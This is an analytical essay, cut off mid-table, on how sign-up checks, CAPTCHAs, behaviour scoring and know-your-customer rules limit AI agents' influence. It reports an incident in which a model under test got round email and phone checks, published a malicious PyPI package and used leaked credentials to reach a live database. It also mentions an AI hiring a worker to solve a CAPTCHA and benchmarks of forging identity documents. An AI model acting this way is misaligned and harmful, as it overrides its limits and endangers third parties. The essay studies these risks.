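# Identity Checks, Reputation and Trust as Limits on the Social Influence of AI Agents

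## Why knowledge of people may not be enough to influence them

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, over many steps towards a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can answer for what it does. An agent can reach some goals by itself, by writing code or filling in a spreadsheet. It can reach others only by social means, that is, by getting other people or institutions to do something, whether by hiring them, persuading them, asking a favour or deceiving them. An agent that tries this faces the same obstacles as any stranger, even though language models hold a great deal of information about people. These obstacles range from sign-up forms and proofs of identity to the caution of whoever reads the message.

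Suppose a woman asks her agent to get a sofa across town by Friday. The agent can't move the sofa itself, so it needs a driver with a van, and any of several hundred would do. It also needs her building's only manager to unlock the goods lift. The driver wants to know whether he will be paid, and the manager wants to know whether the message really comes from the tenant of flat 12, but a well-written message doesn't settle either question.

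### The argument and its premises

On an optimistic view, a model trained on human writing can act through people and institutions because it has learned how they work from negotiation manuals, complaint letters, office gossip and the rules of many institutions. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, accepts much of this. She observes that language models are good at mimicking the markers of a group and at sounding "superficially plausible and wise". She also guesses that persuading most people depends more on fairly standard tactics and a show of fellow feeling than on careful argument.

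The reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The goal requires an act by some other party.
2. That party weighs who is asking before it acts.
3. An unknown agent has no standing with that party: no record, no familiar name, nobody to pursue if things go wrong.
4. So knowledge of people, on its own, falls short of getting the act.

On this view, the agent lacks credibility, meaning others' willingness to act on what a speaker says because of who they believe the speaker is.

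People do weigh who is asking, but identity is only one of the things that can give them reason to trust a request. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) lists four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws and security technologies. He explains that morals and reputation work between people who know each other, while laws and technologies let strangers deal with one another at scale. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the postal arrangement grows into a worldwide service. Similarly, if a booking platform holds the payment in advance, the van driver hardly needs to know who the customer is.

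The claim that an unknown agent has no standing is strongest in law. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes that AIs should gain the power to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as corporations already can. The proposal implies that AIs lack those powers today. But an agent's principal has them, and Schneier insists that a human is always responsible for what an AI does. An agent that writes openly for the tenant of flat 12 can use her standing if the manager can confirm that it represents her. The claim holds in full only for an agent that hides its principal or has none who will vouch for it.

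Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that knowledge of people is not sufficient to influence them. An agent might still use knowledge to acquire standing, since knowledge of how institutions work includes knowledge of which references they accept. Most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to acquire standing this way.

### Why a stranger's words carry little

The economic concept of cheap talk can explain why the manager might ignore a perfectly written message. A message is cheap talk when sending it costs nothing and its content does not directly change anyone's payoff. Whether it carries information depends on whether the speaker and listener want the same thing.

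Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm considers the two equally likely. If Sally would be happiest in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the firm believes what she reports. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so her claim tells the firm nothing. The firm earns 1 if Sally has high ability and gets the demanding job, 3 if she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. Without further information, it expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one. It therefore always gives her the undemanding job, and Sally misses out on the demanding one even when her ability is high. An honest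 agent can fail to persuade for the same reason whenever a dishonest one would have sent the same message.

In most real cases, the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and has somewhat different preferences. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

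Wolitzky (2024) works through a standard special case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Let the urgency of a job be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to respond at exactly the true urgency, while the sender wants a response that is higher by a fixed gap. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. With two possible messages, the dividing line falls at one half minus twice the gap. For a gap of 0.1 that is 0.3, so the sender can credibly convey only whether the urgency is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A sender whose true urgency is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by switching messages. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero and the sender can convey nothing credibly.

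There is one exception, and it matters for agents because it makes knowledge useful. Wolitzky reproduces an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, only wants to make a sale, and faces a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can still credibly say which good is better for the buyer, because it gains equally from selling either. This raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent with two removal jobs on offer could likewise tell a driver which would suit him. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, because even a slight preference between the two goods would seem to drive the seller's recommendation.

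Costly signals can reveal traits that an observer cannot see directly. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each worker has. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets 1.5 units nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, and the employer's beliefs turn out right. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

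In Spence's model, a signal is informative only if sending it is a greater burden for the people the receiver wants to screen out. If education were equally burdensome for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. A long, well-researched personal letter used to take hours, so somebody with hundreds of targets and nothing to offer could not write one to each. An agent can produce such letters in seconds for honest and dishonest principals alike, so by Spence's condition they no longer distinguish the two. A deposit that a cheat would forfeit can still do so, as can a period of poor terms that a newcomer accepts before others trust it.

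Spence also explained why strangers in particular need such signals. A person who appears in a market only once cannot build a reputation for accuracy, as someone who stays for years can, so the cost of the signal takes the place of a reputation.

Identity verification, which is any check that ties an account or a message to a particular person, organisation or agent, makes some lies impossible, difficult or risky to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between two classic approaches, one in which people can withhold information but cannot lie and one in which they can lie freely. A message from the tenant's registered email address falls somewhere on this continuum. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) gives the examples of a framed medical degree and a telephone message. The degree is closer to the end where people cannot lie, because a doctor faces large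 penalties for misrepresenting her credentials, while anyone can leave a message.

Real people follow these models less closely than one might think. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and also to question each other's statements less. They cite a bargaining experiment in which talking let subjects do better than the theoretical maximum, and they take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. People's readiness to believe each other helps both honest and dishonest strangers, so a stranger's words can probably influence people more than the theory predicts.

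### Barnes's evolutionary argument

Barnes uses biology to reach a similar conclusion about strangers. She argues that our ancestors probably faced substantial selection pressure both to manipulate others well and to avoid being manipulated. If a short conversation with an untrusted party could easily change people's behavior in important ways, rivals would have exploited the weakness and selection would have worked against it. So we should not expect to find many easy ways to manipulate people now.

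She also cites the evidence she could find in 2021. Political canvassing in the United States appeared to have small effects, if any. About 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Most propaganda studies with measurable results found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, though people were usually exposed for a few minutes a week. These findings concern human persuaders and mass media, so they are weaker evidence about later AI systems.

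The argument also covers less than its summary suggests, because it concerns only important changes in what people do. Taking a van job at the going rate is not such a change, and a driver has little reason to be suspicious of the offer. Evolved suspicion may also protect people less well in situations our ancestors never faced, such as getting a text message from an account with a familiar name.

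Barnes makes a large exception herself. What holds persuasion back today, she thinks, is the shortage of personal time: a spouse or close friend probably moves a person's views far more than any advertisement, and an AI companion or assistant could supply that kind of contact cheaply to millions. She put rough probabilities on three kinds of system becoming possible, with about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning:

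- 15% for an AI that can talk to a forewarned person and, about half the time, leave them trusting it over other sources for the next few days.
- 30% for a companion that, about half the time, forms a bond over some months and sways opinion as a charismatic partner would.
- 30% for an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that, about half the time, its user turns to it on questions the user cannot check.

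She called these "very made-up numbers", so they deserve little weight. Their order is still informative, because both of the more likely systems win trust through long contact. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further. It argues that people will have every incentive to believe an adviser with a record of being useful, and so rejects the comparison to a door-to-door salesman.

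### A four-factor model

A simple model helps to keep apart the things that can go wrong. Let the chance that one attempt succeeds be a × h × b × c, where:

- a is the chance that the agent gets an account or some other channel to the person;
- h is the chance that the person, given the channel, reads or listens;
- b is the chance that the person, having listened, believes the agent;
- c is the chance that the person, having believed, acts.

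Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chances can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another. Credibility mainly affects b. Knowledge of people helps an agent most with c, because the agent can frame a request so that it is easy to accept. It also helps somewhat with h.

If the four steps had illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of success would be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 6 successes in 1,000 attempts. The table shows how many of the 1,000 attempts would succeed if one step became certain and the others did not change.

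| Step | Starting value | Successes per 1,000 if this step becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a channel (a) | 0.6 | 10 |
| Getting a hearing (h) | 0.2 | 30 |
| Winning belief (b) | 0.1 | 60 |
| Getting the believer to act (c) | 0.5 | 12 |

Perfect skill at the last step only doubles the yield, to 12. Raising belief from 0.1 to 0.8, well short of certainty, gives 48. The smallest factor has the most room to grow, and the reply to the optimist is essentially that belief is the smallest factor for unknown agents. With other values, a different factor could easily be the smallest. In practice, the factors also depend on each other. If the agent wins over more sceptical people, some of them will believe it and still do nothing, so c may fall as b rises.

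### Anyone, or one person in particular

A 0.6% success rate is hopeless for the goods lift, because only the building manager can unlock it. Raising belief to 0.8 increases the chance to 4.8%, or about one in 21. Asking again helps less than one might hope, because whatever put the manager off the first time will usually put him off again.

For the van, the same 0.6% is more than enough. If the agent writes to 1,000 drivers and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.994^1000, or about 99.8%. The chance passes one half after 116 messages. If only five people could serve the agent's goal, the chance that at least one agrees is about 3%, which is much closer to the manager's case.

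That calculation depends heavily on each message succeeding or failing independently of the others. Suppose instead that all 1,000 messages go out through a single account, and that the 0.6 is the chance of getting that account. The average number of successes is still 6 in 1,000, but now there is a 40% chance that no message goes out, and the chance of finding a driver drops from 99.8% to about 60%. Or suppose every driver consults the same register of approved customers, and the 0.1 is the chance that the agent is on it. Then the chance of finding a driver is about 10%. A shared check can therefore stop an agent that would have got past at least one of a thousand separate checks, even if drivers are no more suspicious on average.

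### When credibility is a bottleneck and when it is a cost

If many people could serve an agent's goal and it can message them at little expense, low credibility only means that it must send more messages. At a success rate of 0.006, an agent needs about 167 attempts on average for each success; at 0.048, it needs about 21. Payment can also make belief less necessary, as when a driver receives his fee before he sets off. And if an agent's principal will vouch for it, a phone call may be enough to confirm the connection.

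Credibility becomes a bottleneck when the goal depends on one person or a few people who will accept only evidence that a stranger cannot buy or borrow. It can also become a bottleneck when anyone could help achieve the goal, if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that a platform permanently bans the agent. An agent with a success rate of 0.006 per attempt then has only about a 38% chance of ever succeeding, no matter how many people it could ask. If the chance of being believed is 0.8 instead of 0.1, the chance of ever succeeding rises to about 83%.

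## Sign-up checks: CAPTCHAs, email addresses and phone numbers

A platform that can ban an agent can also refuse it an account. The tenant's agent can't write to any van drivers until it has an account on the site where they advertise. Sign-up therefore largely determines the first factor in the four-factor model, the chance of getting a channel. Opening an account usually means passing a test for automated software and giving an email address, and some sites also require a phone number or a payment card. Sites use these checks to keep software out and to make it expensive to open accounts in bulk, but the checks don't establish a new user's legal identity.

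### How one check leads to another

To check an email address, a site sends it a link or a code. A response shows only that whoever is signing up can read that inbox. Many email providers require a phone number before they open an inbox, and they check it by texting a code. A phone number usually costs money, and buying one online requires a card or another account with funds in it. Banks must by law verify the identity of customers who get cards. These checks can therefore lead back to a check of legal identity, even though the original site never checks a passport.

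This arrangement is cheap for the site because other companies do most of the checking. It can also meet Spence's condition for an informative signal, since it is a greater burden for the visitors the site wants to screen out. An ordinary person already has an inbox and a phone, so the checks take her a minute. Somebody who wants 10,000 accounts would have to pay $20,000, at an illustrative $2 per phone number. But an agent that needs only one account would pay $2, or nothing if its principal lends it her own address and number.

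An agent also needs only one email provider that will give it an address the site accepts. Suppose that one provider in ten opens inboxes without a phone number, and that the site accepts addresses from all of them. If the providers set their policies independently, an agent that tries 20 providers has an 88% chance of finding at least one that doesn't require a phone number. The site could accept addresses from only one or two strict providers, but it would lose honest customers who use others. It can instead block providers known to hand out throwaway addresses, though new ones keep appearing.

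### What a CAPTCHA measures

A CAPTCHA is a website test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes the original as a practical reverse Turing test, in which a machine judges whether the other party is human. A later version, reCAPTCHA, used people's answers to digitise scanned text.

A CAPTCHA relies on tasks that nearly everyone can do and software can't. A United Nations University article describes that premise as "collapsing", because vision models can now pick out the buses and traffic lights in a grid of street photos. Tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people are becoming more common. *aCAPTCHA* points out that an ordinary website can't use them, since its test is meant to let people in. The paper proposes using them, with a time limit, for services that want to admit only agents.

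Even a CAPTCHA that works perfectly doesn't measure identity or intentions, so a swindler can solve it as easily as anyone else. Software can also get through if a person solves the puzzle for it, as GPT-4 arranged with a hired worker in a safety test. A CAPTCHA also obstructs an agent with a respectable principal as much as one whose principal is hidden. *Open CaptchaWorld*, a benchmark of 225 CAPTCHAs of 20 types, describes them as a "critical bottleneck" for agents doing ordinary work on the web. One response is to let declared agents skip the puzzle by using signed credentials.

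Passing a CAPTCHA is strong evidence that a user is human only if people pass much more often than software does. Suppose that software makes 10% of sign-up attempts and that people pass 95% of the time. If software passes 5% of the time, it gets about 0.6% of the new accounts. If it passes 60% of the time, it gets about 6.6%. If it passes as often as people do, it gets 10%, so the CAPTCHA takes up users' time without reducing software's share.

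### How often agents solve the puzzles

The clearest published measurement of how well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs is Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, which covers three models released in 2025. Roundtable connected each model to Browser Use, an open-source framework for operating web browsers, and sent it to Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, which shows a grid of images and asks the visitor to select every square containing a given object, such as a motorcycle. The instructions allowed each agent up to five challenges per trial, and a trial counted as a success if the agent passed the CAPTCHA.

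Google's system chose among three kinds of challenge. A static challenge shows a fixed grid of nine images. A reload challenge replaces each image after it is clicked. A cross-tile challenge uses a grid of sixteen squares, and the target object can span several of them. The table gives each model's pass rate on whole trials, then its success rate on single challenges of each kind.

| Model | Trials passed | Static | Reload | Cross-tile |
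|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 47.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 56.3% | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

There were only 75 trials. The percentages fit 25 trials per model, with 15 successes for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-5. A 95% confidence interval for Claude's pass rate runs from about 41% to 77%. GPT-5 did worse largely because it reasoned at length and clicked and unclicked the same squares until the challenge timed out. All three models did badly on cross-tile challenges, where they nearly always selected perfect rectangles, whatever the shape of the object. The researchers found these the easiest of the three challenge types to solve themselves.

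CAPTCHAs may be harder for agents on real sign-up forms than in this test, because the demonstration page spared them some technical complications that arise when a site embeds a CAPTCHA in its own pages. The researchers also have a commercial reason to show that image puzzles are weak, since they work for a company that is building a rival way of telling people from software. Still, they published the agents' many failures as well as their successes. If the trials were evenly split, the agents worked through 388 images to pass 36 times, or about 11 images per pass.

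Later reports give higher rates. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes how the security company Arkose Labs and others introduced puzzles that require spatial reasoning and game-like logic, such as rotating objects or matching icons, once vision models could handle plain recognition. The paper reports that pass rates on one such puzzle, "Bingo", exceeded 90% by February 2026. That figure is for a single puzzle and comes from a paper that proposes harder ones. The newest models the paper names are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, so published solve rates probably understate what current agents can do.

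hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, maintains that its puzzles are still highly effective. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But part of its reasoning is that puzzles raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, which could be true even if agents solve most of them. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* dismisses existing defences as "merely speed bumps", and the two positions are closer than they sound, because a speed bump matters a great deal to somebody in a hurry. At 11 images per pass and an assumed 20 seconds per image, one account takes under four minutes of puzzle-solving, while 10,000 accounts take about 600 hours. An operator can spread those hours over many machines but still has to pay for them. An agent that wants a single account will hardly notice the delay.

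### From puzzles to behaviour scores

Many sites now use background software to score visitors on how they move and click and on details of their browser and connection. A site can let high scorers straight in and give low scorers a puzzle or ask them for a phone number. Most people then never see a puzzle, and being good at puzzles helps an agent less.

Older bot detection looked for simple scripts, which behave quite unlike people. An AI agent is harder to spot because it can operate a real browser and use a page much as a person would. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five invisible systems, from Google, hCaptcha, Fingerprint, Cloudflare and Roundtable itself, and finds significant differences in how well they detect agents. Because Roundtable was ranking its own system against competitors, the results need independent confirmation.

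There is better evidence that agents can be identified by how they solve a CAPTCHA. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) tested people and agents on two kinds of image CAPTCHA, one with separate pictures in a grid and one with a single picture cut into tiles. The two groups scored about the same, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.77). But the order in which they clicked, and how often they switched between rows and columns, reliably distinguished the agents from the people.

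The equal scores contrast with the earlier results on cross-tile challenges, where three models got almost nothing right. Better agents are one likely reason. Differences in set-up may be another, since slow agents ran out of time on Google's page. There may also be a modest gap that a sample of about 100 was too small to detect.

After CAPTCHAs, Agrawal's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* turns to 30 tasks based on cognitive psychology. It finds no correlation between how closely an AI system's answers resemble people's answers and how closely its way of reaching them resembles theirs. If that holds up, better puzzle-solving won't by itself give agents human-like behaviour scores. An agent whose developer has trained it to imitate human clicking is a harder case, and Agrawal leaves open whether the method can withstand deliberate evasion.

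Another drawback of behaviour scores is that a site must decide how much suspicion is enough to stop a sign-up. Suppose that 9,000 people and 1,000 agents sign up in a day. A strict threshold that catches 80% of the agents and flags 5% of the people stops 800 agents and 450 people, so more than a third of those stopped are human. A looser threshold that catches 50% of the agents and flags 1% of the people stops 500 agents and 90 people. A site that wants to grow has good reason to prefer the looser threshold, or to give everyone it flags another chance.

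### What retries add

An agent that fails a check can often try again. If trials are independent, an agent that passes 60% of the time, as Claude did, has a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance of passing at least once in two trials and a 93.6% chance in three. At GPT-5's rate of 28%, the chances are about 48% and 63%. Each of Roundtable's trials allowed several challenges, so these pass rates already include retries, and a second trial means coming back for another session.

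Attempts are rarely independent, though. An agent that fails because it can't do cross-tile puzzles will probably fail the next one too. At Claude's 47.1% success rate on static challenges, five independent attempts would get it through about 96% of the time. Its measured success rate on cross-tile challenges was zero, so retrying those would probably almost never work. The overall figure of 60% combines easy and hard cases, and retrying helps much less with the hard ones.

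Websites can also penalize failure. A rate limit, which caps the number of attempts in a given period, only delays an agent that can wait, while a permanent block ends its attempts. The table compares three invented cases with the same 60% average pass rate. In the first, all attempts are independent. In the second, half of all sites use a puzzle the agent passes 90% of the time, the other half use one it passes 30% of the time, and the agent keeps retrying the same site. In the third, each failure carries a 50% chance of a permanent block.

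| Trials allowed | Independent | Easy and hard sites | Blocking after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 75% |

With blocking, almost all of the benefit of retrying comes from the first retry, and the chance of success never rises above 75%. But a block works only if the site recognises the agent when it returns, and the site has little information to identify a visitor without an account. Retrying the CAPTCHA also doesn't help the agent pass the other checks. An agent that is certain to solve the CAPTCHA but has only a 10% chance of getting a phone number will open the account at most 10% of the time, unless it can find a way to sign up without a phone number.

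### The PyPI account

A test that went wrong showed how an agent behaves when it meets several of these checks in a row. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, had to break into a fictional firm's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, the model could reach the real internet. It was also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

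Among the fictional firm's files, the model found instructions for employees to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. To do this it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and its various attempts to get money for one failed. Finally, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and used the new address to open the account and upload the package.

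A later assessment by Anthropic numbers the model's 1,881 actions in the session. The model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, tried many email providers from action 85 to action 300, and then looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money until action 560. It published the package at around action 1,400, so roughly 1,300 actions, or 70% of the session, separated the decision from the upload. The runs that Anthropic investigated each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, whereas a person with an inbox can open such an account in minutes.

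The stricter checks worked, in that the model never obtained a phone number or the money for one. But they protected only the email providers that required a number. PyPI accepted an address from a provider that didn't require one, so the model didn't need to pass the checks it had failed.

Sign-up checks can also warn an agent that it is dealing with a real service. At action 81, the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but concluded that it was fairly sure the internet was simulated. To test how much such clues mattered, Anthropic reran the model from action 67, just before it committed to the plan, and added clearer signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be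 real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

What the model believed is still disputed. Anthropic first said the model had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the case that way. Anthropic later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. This hardly matters for judging the sign-up checks, because PyPI received the same form either way, but it matters more for predicting how often other agents would go to such lengths. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, against roughly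 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An agent that gives up early may never get past an email form that a more persistent one would eventually get through.

This single run shows that an agent without money or a phone number can get through a real service's sign-up checks, but not how often one would succeed. Most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, which made the model, though the company has released the transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

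Once the account existed, the model didn't have to win anyone's trust, because fifteen outside systems installed the package automatically. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolated environments to look for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems provided a defence after sign-up by removing the package within about an hour, but this was too late to protect that company.

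Automatic installation replaced the last three steps in the four-factor model, so the only obstacle was getting the account. An account on the van drivers' site would help the tenant's agent much less, because a driver would still have to read its message and decide whether to believe he would be paid.

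## Proof of legal identity: know-your-customer checks

The driver doubts he'll be paid, so the tenant's agent could pay him in advance. To do that, it needs a bank account or a card, which a bank will provide only after a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Governments require banks and other regulated firms to verify customers' identities in this way to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, which are easier when nobody can tell whose money is moving. An AI agent acting alone may find a KYC check harder to pass than any CAPTCHA, although the checks weren't aimed at AI agents.

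### What a bank has to find out

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, an edition of that standard from the task force's Caribbean counterpart, begins by prohibiting anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. National and European laws fill in the details. A thorough check has six steps:

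1. The bank collects personal details. The American rule, set out in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, asks for a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for Americans is a taxpayer number. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) adds place of birth and nationality.
2. It verifies them. An American bank can examine a passport or driving licence, compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, or do both. It must end up with a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.
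3. It may match a face. Many banks that open accounts online compare a selfie or short video with the photo on the document. The American rule doesn't itself require this, and neither does the EU regulation's article on verification.
4. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for the people behind it. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these are the human beings who own at least 25% of the company or control it in some other way.
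5. It screens names against official lists, such as lists of suspected terrorists in the United States and of people under financial sanctions in the EU.
6. It monitors the account afterwards. Under the EU regulation, the bank must check that transactions fit what it knows about the customer, and must update its information at least every five years, or every year for riskier customers.

If an EU bank can't complete the required steps, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting the case to the authorities. An American bank has more discretion and can let a customer use the account on limited terms while it finishes verifying her identity, but it must have procedures for closing the account if verification fails.

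The EU regulation applies only from 10 July 2027, and some of its practical requirements are still being worked out. In February 2026, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) was seeking comments on draft standards that will specify which independent sources a bank can use to verify a customer's details (*Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, 2026).

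### Why an agent can't pass honestly by itself

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a person or organisation that the law can pursue, and an AI agent is neither. A more capable model can solve harder CAPTCHAs, because they test ability, but it still has no date of birth, nationality or taxpayer number. American banks must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account is closed, so investigators can still find the customer long after the money has moved.

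An AI agent can't avoid the need for a human being by registering a company. If an EU bank can't find anyone who owns or controls a company, it must record that fact and identify the company's senior managers instead. The bank must also ask for the names of any nominees, who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf. Lawmakers could change this by giving AIs legal personhood, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes. Unless they do, an agent needs a principal or a false identity to get a bank account.

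Know-your-customer checks are fairly easy for an agent with an honest principal. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual American bank examiners use, explains that when an agent opens an account for somebody else, the bank must identify that person, because she is the customer. The manual covers human agents, but by the same reasoning the tenant would be the customer if her software filled in the form.

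The EU regulation also requires the bank to identify anyone who acts for the customer and confirm that the customer has authorised them. This provision is also written for human representatives, since the bank must collect their birth date. A bank would therefore probably treat an AI agent as the customer's tool. But the bank must carry out a new check whenever it doubts that it is dealing with the customer or her authorised representative. An agent that logs in as the tenant could raise that doubt, which is one reason for proposals to give agents their own "know your agent" credentials.

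### Which means of influence need a legal identity

KYC or similar checks cover much, but far from all, of what an agent could use to influence people. The table shows what is usually required, though practice varies by country and company.

| Means of influence | Proof of legal identity |
|---|---|
| Bank account or payment card | Required by law |
| Job on a payroll | Usual, for tax and employment law |
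| Phone contract | Common, and some countries also require it for prepaid numbers |
| Political advertising | Common on large platforms |
| Web hosting | Sometimes; often a payment card is enough |
| Account at a cryptocurrency exchange | Required in many countries |
| Cryptocurrency wallet run by its owner | None |
| Free email account | Rare, though a phone number may be necessary |
| Account on a social network | Rare |

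An agent without a legal identity can talk to almost anyone, but know-your-customer (KYC) checks make it hard for the agent to pay them through ordinary channels. It therefore has trouble backing its words with a deposit, since most ways of paying one require an account in somebody's name. It can still send messages with no money behind them, but these are the least believable.

Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Anyone can create a wallet with software alone, and two wallet owners can pay each other without a bank. The check usually comes when one of them exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Under the EU regulation, a cryptocurrency firm must carry out a full check on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more and at least verify the customer's identity on smaller ones. A driver who sells cryptocurrency for euros through such a firm will have to pass that check himself. An agent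 may never face an identity check if it can find people willing to accept cryptocurrency.

EU supervisors can also exempt certain prepaid products from the identity check if they hold no more than €150, can't be reloaded and can't be turned into cash or cryptocurrency. This would cover many gift cards, but an agent couldn't use one to pay a removal firm. The exemption matters more for buying small items that help an agent pass other checks, though the agent would still need money to buy the card.

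### How agents did in a simulated check

*RepliBench*, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the abilities an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In the KYC task, an agent must fool a simple verification system with a selfie and a matching picture of an invented identity document. The paper reports that the five models it tested struggled to pass, while the Institute's *RepliBench* announcement, which counts seven models, says they failed the task completely. The models often submitted crude drawings of identity cards.

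These failures stand out because the models did well elsewhere. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it with a success rate of only about 7% per attempt if attempts are independent.

In the money tasks, the models could handle cryptocurrency transactions and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but the Institute concluded that they would still face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". Even an agent that knows how to persuade people can fail when the decision depends on a document. Simulated people may be more generous than real ones, so the result is better evidence of the barrier than of the models' ability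 to persuade.

These results cover the models of early 2025. The AI Security Institute expected KYC scores to rise substantially because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Later in 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The report mentions KYC checks among the abilities the benchmark covers but gives no separate score for them, so the 60% figure is not a pass rate for identity checks.

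The Institute also found that models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at later stages such as keeping their copies running. It cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success at them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. *AI Security Institute's 5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise reports the improvement only in "controlled, simplified environments". Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the complete failure of early 2025 is weak evidence about what agents can forge today.

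A higher score on the simulated task wouldn't mean that agents could open bank accounts. The task requires two matching pictures, both supplied by the applicant. Better image generation weakens checks that depend on how a document looks, but a bank can also compare the applicant's details with records she doesn't control, such as a credit history or a government database. Generating a better image doesn't create a matching entry in those records. The EU regulation also accepts certain forms of official electronic identification in place of a document.

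### Attempted and successful identity fraud

Human fraudsters already open accounts under false identities. Some use a synthetic identity, which combines real details, such as another person's identification number, with invented ones. Others use a deepfake, an AI-generated image or video, to pass a face match. Evidence about these frauds is relevant to AI agents because it concerns real checks. However, counts of detected fraud are easy to misread, because a bank can count the false applications it stops on the day they arrive but learns only later, if at all, about the ones it accepted.

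Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 false applications in one year and stops 950 of them. The next year it receives 10,000 and stops 9,800:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False applications | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Stopped | 950 | 9,800 |
| Accounts opened | 50 | 200 |
| Success rate | 5% | 2% |

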